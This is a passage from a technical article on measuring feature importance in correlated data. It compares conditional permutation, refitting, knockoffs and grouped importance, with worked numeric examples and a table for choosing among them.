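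Debeer and Strobl found that the original software was also slow, that its scores varied too much between datasets, and that its test for associated continuous features missed U-shaped relations. With more rows, it conditioned on weaker associations. Debeer and Strobl's replacement picks the associated features separately for each tree and ran more than ten times faster on the protein data. The analyst can also set how strong an association must be for the method to condition on it, which moves the score toward the marginal or the partial end of their scale.

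### When the replacement values are wrong

If the separate model predicts $x_2$ poorly, the residuals are still correlated with $x_1$, and shuffling them breaks that correlation. If the separate model's coefficient is $0.8 - d$ instead of 0.8, the score of $x_2$ settles at $0.004d + 0.02d^2$. This is 0.0006 when $d = 0.1$. When $d = 0.8$, the coefficient is 0 and the score is the same 0.016 as before.

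Residual shuffling also assumes that each feature equals a prediction from the others plus a residual that is independent of them. Jointly normal features satisfy this, but a feature such as $x_2 = x_1 e$, where $e$ is mean-zero noise independent of $x_1$, does not, because its spread depends on $x_1$. The best prediction of $x_2$ is 0 in every row, so the residual is $x_2$ itself, and shuffling the residuals is the same as shuffling $x_2$. Rows with $x_1$ near 0 can then get large values of $x_2$ that never occur there.

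Adding a shuffled residual can also give impossible values for yes-or-no features. If the separate model predicts 0.9 for a patient and the shuffle adds a residual of 0.7, the patient gets a value of 1.6 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Chamma and colleagues suggest changing step 4 to draw the new value from the rows that share a leaf with the patient in a random forest. *xplainfi* includes a fast sampler, which assumes normal features and handles only numbers, and a slower one based on adversarial random forests, which also handles categories. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) adds a setting that moves this slower kind of sampler between conditional and marginal importance.

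### Keeping the shuffled points inside the data

Even a good prediction plus a genuine residual can land outside the data. Take two features that are uniform between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.95. In a row near the upper end, the prediction may be 0.97, and a residual of 0.1 from the middle of the range gives 1.07. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Rudin and their colleagues fix this by changing the scale before the shuffle:

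1. Replace each value with the value of a standard normal variable that has the same rank. The median becomes 0, and a value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Predict feature $j$ from the others on this scale, shuffle the residuals and add them back.
3. Convert the result back to the original scale by rank.

A converted value can't leave the feature's observed range. The researchers prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after step 1.

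They tested this on the ten-feature design of Hooker and Mentch. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ under the true function is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. The linear model and the neural network came close to 0.033, while the random forest varied more. (The design has no correlated null feature, so it does not test for false positives.)

On the Boston housing data, the method lowered the crime rate's score in the linear regression from about 95 to 0.65, and it lowered the zoning feature's score similarly. Highway access and the tax rate then ranked highest, as they did in the neural network. In the neural network, the ordinary score for highway access was about 300% higher than the conditional score.

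The guarantee does not hold for other kinds of dependence. For the sine and cosine of a random angle, the best prediction of one from the other is zero on the normal scale too, so the method again reduces to ordinary shuffling and produces rows that do not lie on the circle.

### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-out refitting avoids replacement values altogether. The analyst trains a second model $\hat{f}_{-j}$ on the table without feature $j$ and compares the two models on the test rows:

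$$LOCO_j = \frac{1}{n_{test}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{test}} \left[ \left(y_i - \hat{f}_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\right)^2 - \left(y_i - \hat{f}(x_i)\right)^2 \right]$$

Comparing the full model with one retrained without the feature avoids predictions for impossible rows, but it requires a full round of training for each feature. Conditional permutation also requires a model for each feature, but a lasso or a small forest may be enough, because features are often related to each other in simple ways even when their relationship to the outcome is complex.

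For a null feature, the score converges to the excess error of the smaller model minus that of the full one. In the running example, least squares without $x_2$ would give $x_1$ a weight of about 0.98. The excess error is 0.0004 without $x_2$ and 0.004 with it, so $x_2$ scores −0.0036. This is typical of least squares, because each coefficient it estimates adds about $\sigma^2/n_{train}$ to the error on new rows. Dropping a null feature therefore lowers the error by that amount on average, whatever the correlations. This makes null features look slightly harmful, which protects against false positives.

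Other models don't have this protection. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* gives two reasons why the errors of the two models don't cancel. The models are optimised separately and may reach different solutions, and models with different numbers of features have different typical errors. If the full neural network happened to train better than the smaller one, the feature would look useful on any test set. In the simulations of *AICO* (2025), which proposes another significance test, refitting flagged null features substantially more often than the other methods did, and the paper suggests the mismatch between the two models as a cause. By contrast, in Chamma and colleagues' benchmark, refitting kept the false positive rate at 5% but detected few real effects.

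Hooker and Mentch also consider shuffling the column and retraining on the shuffled table, which keeps the number of features the same and makes the two models easier to compare. They show that for linear models, this score and the conditional score are both about twice the refitting score. In the running example, a perfect model gives $x_1$ a conditional score of 0.72 and a refitting score of 0.36, so halving the conditional score makes the two comparable.

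### Why conditional permutation has two chances to be right

In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion prove that the conditional score of a null feature goes to zero if either of the two fitted models is good. They call this double robustness. Let $\tilde{X}$ be a row whose replacement value comes from the feature's true distribution given the others, and let $\tilde{X}'$ be the row that the analyst actually generates. For squared error and independent noise, the expected score of a null feature is

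$$E\left[\left(\hat{f}(\tilde{X}) - \hat{f}(\tilde{X}')\right)^2 + 2\left(m(\tilde{X}) - \hat{f}(\tilde{X})\right)\left(\hat{f}(\tilde{X}) - \hat{f}(\tilde{X}')\right)\right]$$

where $m$ is the true regression function. Both terms contain the difference between the predictions for the two rows. That difference is zero if the replacement values are right, because the rows are then the same. It is also zero if $\hat{f}$ ignores feature $j$, because the wrong replacement then changes nothing. In the running example, the two terms are the $0.02d^2$ and $0.004d$ found above.

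The proof gives two routes to avoiding false positives, each with its own conditions. Good replacement values are enough if the model is continuous and the error measure is continuous and bounded. This excludes random forests, whose predictions change in steps. The other route requires the model to stop responding to null features as its training set grows, which is hardest to justify when features are strongly correlated. Refitting lacks the safeguard of a second route because it needs both of its models to be accurate.

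When both models are reasonably good, their errors multiply. For a linear outcome and normal features, the researchers prove that the average bias of the conditional score falls as $1/n_{train}^2$, while that of refitting falls as $1/n_{train}$. In the running example, with noise of variance 1 and least squares for every model, the average scores of $x_2$ are:

| Training rows | Ordinary permutation | Refitting | Conditional permutation |
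|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | −0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 300 | 0.012 | −0.0033 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.0036 | −0.0010 | 0.000002 |

The last column is $2/n_{train}^2$, twice the variance of $\hat{w}_2$ times the variance of $d$. As in the proof, the two models learn from separate rows, here $n_{train}$ for each. Paillard and colleagues similarly conclude that, for general models, the main error in conditional importance comes from the replacement values. Averaging several outcome models therefore helps conditional importance much less than it helps refitting.

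### A standard error that shrinks too fast

Getting a valid p-value is harder than getting a score near zero. The usual test divides the score by its standard error and assumes that the fitted models' remaining errors are negligible compared with that standard error. This works when the standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the model errors shrink faster. For a null feature, though, the standard error also shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the running example it is proportional to $|\hat{w}_2|$, so with a hundred times as many training and test rows it falls to a hundredth of its size instead of a tenth. Model errors that would otherwise be too small to matter may then distort the test. Methods that refit the model have the same problem.

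Chamma and colleagues used the usual test, and it kept the false-positive rate at 5% in their simulations. This is probably because, when the model is fixed and the replacement values are accurate, the increases in prediction error for a feature with no effect average zero over the rows and the normal approximation holds. There is no guarantee that the test works as well with less accurate models.

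An established correction adds $c/\sqrt{n}$ to the margin a score must exceed, where $c$ may be the standard deviation of the outcome. This is safe, but it can miss weak effects. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 0.2, the other features predict 64% of its variance, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1.41. The feature's conditional score is about 0.029, but with 1,000 rows the correction alone is 0.045, so the test would miss it. Because the bias of the conditional score shrinks quickly, Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose $c/n^{\gamma}$ with any $\gamma$ below 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the correction is 0.0014 and the feature would probably pass.

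In a test on a linear outcome with 100 features, a quarter of them important, the $c/n$ version kept false positives at 5% and found more of the important features than refitting did. A variant of refitting that uses different rows for the two models, to avoid the vanishing standard error, had little power and needed many rows to control its error rate.

They also propose the Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences between each row's error before and after the shuffle and needs no standard error. They prove that its false positive rate is at most the chosen level plus the total variation distance between the generated and true conditional distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If that distance is 0.03, a 5% test flags at most 8% of null features. On a breast cancer dataset with an added null feature, the $c/n$ correction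 was too strict and detected no features, while the Wilcoxon test detected important features and controlled the error rate.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic versions of the features that the analyst generates all at once, without using the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. In the running example, a knockoff of $x_2$ must therefore correlate with $x_1$ at 0.8, as $x_2$ does.

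The analyst then fits a model, often a lasso, to the originals and knockoffs together and gives each feature a statistic $W_j$, such as the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. A null feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the sign of its $W_j$ is a coin flip. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many null features have large positive ones. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, the analyst selects the features with $W_j \ge T$, where $T$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

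$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

If 30 features score above $t$ and two score below $-t$, the ratio is $(1 + 2)/30 = 0.1$, which just meets the limit for $q = 0.1$. Because of the added 1, the method at this level must select at least ten features or none, so it is of no use in a table with only two causes.

Unlike the shuffled copies in Boruta, a good knockoff is as likely as the null feature to stand in for a correlated cause. A bad knockoff lacks this property. For example, if the knockoff of $x_2$ correlates with $x_1$ at only 0.5, then $x_2$ is the better substitute whenever the lasso shrinks the weight of $x_1$, and the $W_j$ of $x_2$ will be positive more than half the time. *When Knockoffs fail* (Blain, Thirion and colleagues, 2024) reports that this property is difficult to check in practice and that its failure can greatly inflate false positives.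 The paper proposes a diagnostic and a repair, which builds each knockoff from a model that predicts the feature from all the others. The repair restored error control in simulations and in experiments based on brain images.

Theory suggests that knockoffs can tolerate small errors in the estimated feature distribution. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) derives how much such errors break the symmetry, and *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which approximate knockoffs still control the false discovery rate in large samples. But on the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found that knockoffs removed much less of the extrapolation than shuffled residuals did, even with the same normal scale for both. The zoning feature still scored 54 with knockoffs, compared with 0.7 with shuffled residuals.

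*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) presents a method that needs neither exact knockoffs nor a test set. It generates two replacement values for feature $j$ in each row, one from a prediction based on the other features and one from a prediction that also uses the outcome. If feature $j$ is null, the outcome adds nothing and the two prediction functions are the same, so neither replacement should give smaller errors on average. If the feature matters, the replacement that uses the outcome fits better. A Wilcoxon test on the two sets of errors gives exact p-values for any trained model when the two prediction functions are known. In practice the analyst estimates them, so the p-values are approximate.

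### A cheap warning for forests

Before using any of these methods, an analyst can use the distance test in *TRIP* to check whether ordinary shuffling makes a random forest extrapolate. Foote and Krizanc also applied the test to 178 Italian wines with 13 measured properties. The properties whose ordinary scores most exceeded their conditional scores, such as proline and alcohol, had the lowest p-values.

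Since the test fails when there are many features, the researchers first compress such tables into a few components, each a sum of different features. In a prostate cancer dataset, they reduced 630 genes to seven components. The three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional scores, though with only 34 test patients this is weak evidence. The researchers advise against a fixed cutoff of 0.05, because conditional scores may still be worth computing at higher p-values when features rank closely. The test only identifies which scores need checking, and cannot tell null features from useful ones.

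### The shared cost: near-duplicates

All these methods ask what a feature adds to the others, so they share a weakness. Suppose that $y = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1, and that both features have real effects. Even a perfect model gives each of them a tiny conditional score when they are near-copies:

| Correlation | Ordinary score of each | Conditional score of each | Test rows needed to detect one |
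|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | about 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 | about 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.049 | about 260 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.010 | about 1,200 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 | about 12,000 |

The last column is for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test with many shuffles. At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst with 200 test rows would avoid a false positive but would probably miss both features, which do affect the outcome, and might conclude that nothing in the table does.

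Chamma and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that it follows from the definition of conditional importance, not from their algorithm. Hooker and Mentch found a likely case in the hourly bicycle-rental data. Temperature ranked high on the forest's ordinary importance score, but low when they retrained the forest with that column shuffled. The public version of these data also has a "feels-like" temperature column that is nearly a copy. Temperature surely affects how many people cycle, but a model needs only one of the two columns.

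### Scoring groups of features

The usual response is to score near-duplicates together. Shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair, so that each row's two values stay together, gives the pair a score of $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho = 0.99$, the pair scores 1.99, although each feature alone scores 0.01.

Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, combine grouping with conditional permutation. They predict the whole group from the features outside it and shuffle the group's residuals together, which keeps the relations inside the group intact. Correlation between groups then no longer creates false positives. In one of their simulations, the data had 1,000 rows and ten groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.8 within groups and up to 0.8 between them, and the outcome depended on one feature from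 each of five groups. They report that the method controlled the error rate even when groups were strongly correlated. It also takes less computation, because 50 features in ten groups need ten extra models instead of 50.

Testing groups is less precise than testing individual features. A significant group contains at least one feature that matters, but the test can't identify which, and in that simulation four of the five features in each such group have no effect. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) tries to recover some detail by clustering the features into a tree of nested groups and testing along its branches. The method passes a group's importance down to its parts, so that the importance does not vanish when the parts are highly correlated.

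Analysts can group features by subject knowledge, such as brain regions or gene pathways, or by clustering. Neither approach should use outcomes from the rows reserved for the test, because that would favour groups that look important by chance.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on the analyst's aim and on $R_j$, which the analyst gets by predicting each feature from the others. Conditional permutation already needs these predictions.

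| Aim | Data | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what a deployed model relies on | Any correlation | Ordinary permutation importance on a test set | Does not identify null features |
| Find features that add information | All $R_j$ below about 0.3 | Ordinary permutation importance with a test | Slightly too many false positives |
| Find features that add information | Some $R_j$ higher | Conditional permutation with a Wilcoxon test | One simple model per feature |
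| Measure the accuracy lost by not collecting a feature | Few features, or a model that trains quickly | Refitting | One full round of training per feature |
| Report many discoveries with a set false discovery rate | At least dozens of features whose joint distribution is well understood | Knockoffs, with a diagnostic | A joint model of all the features |
| Find causes among near-duplicates | Some $R_j$ above about 0.95 | Conditional permutation of groups | Conclusions only about groups |

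The cutoffs are rough and come from the calculations for least squares. At $R_j = 0.3$ and an 80/20 split, the ordinary test flags just under 6% of null features instead of 5%. Forests and other models that learn more slowly can have higher false positive rates, so conditional permutation is the safer default for them even at modest correlations.
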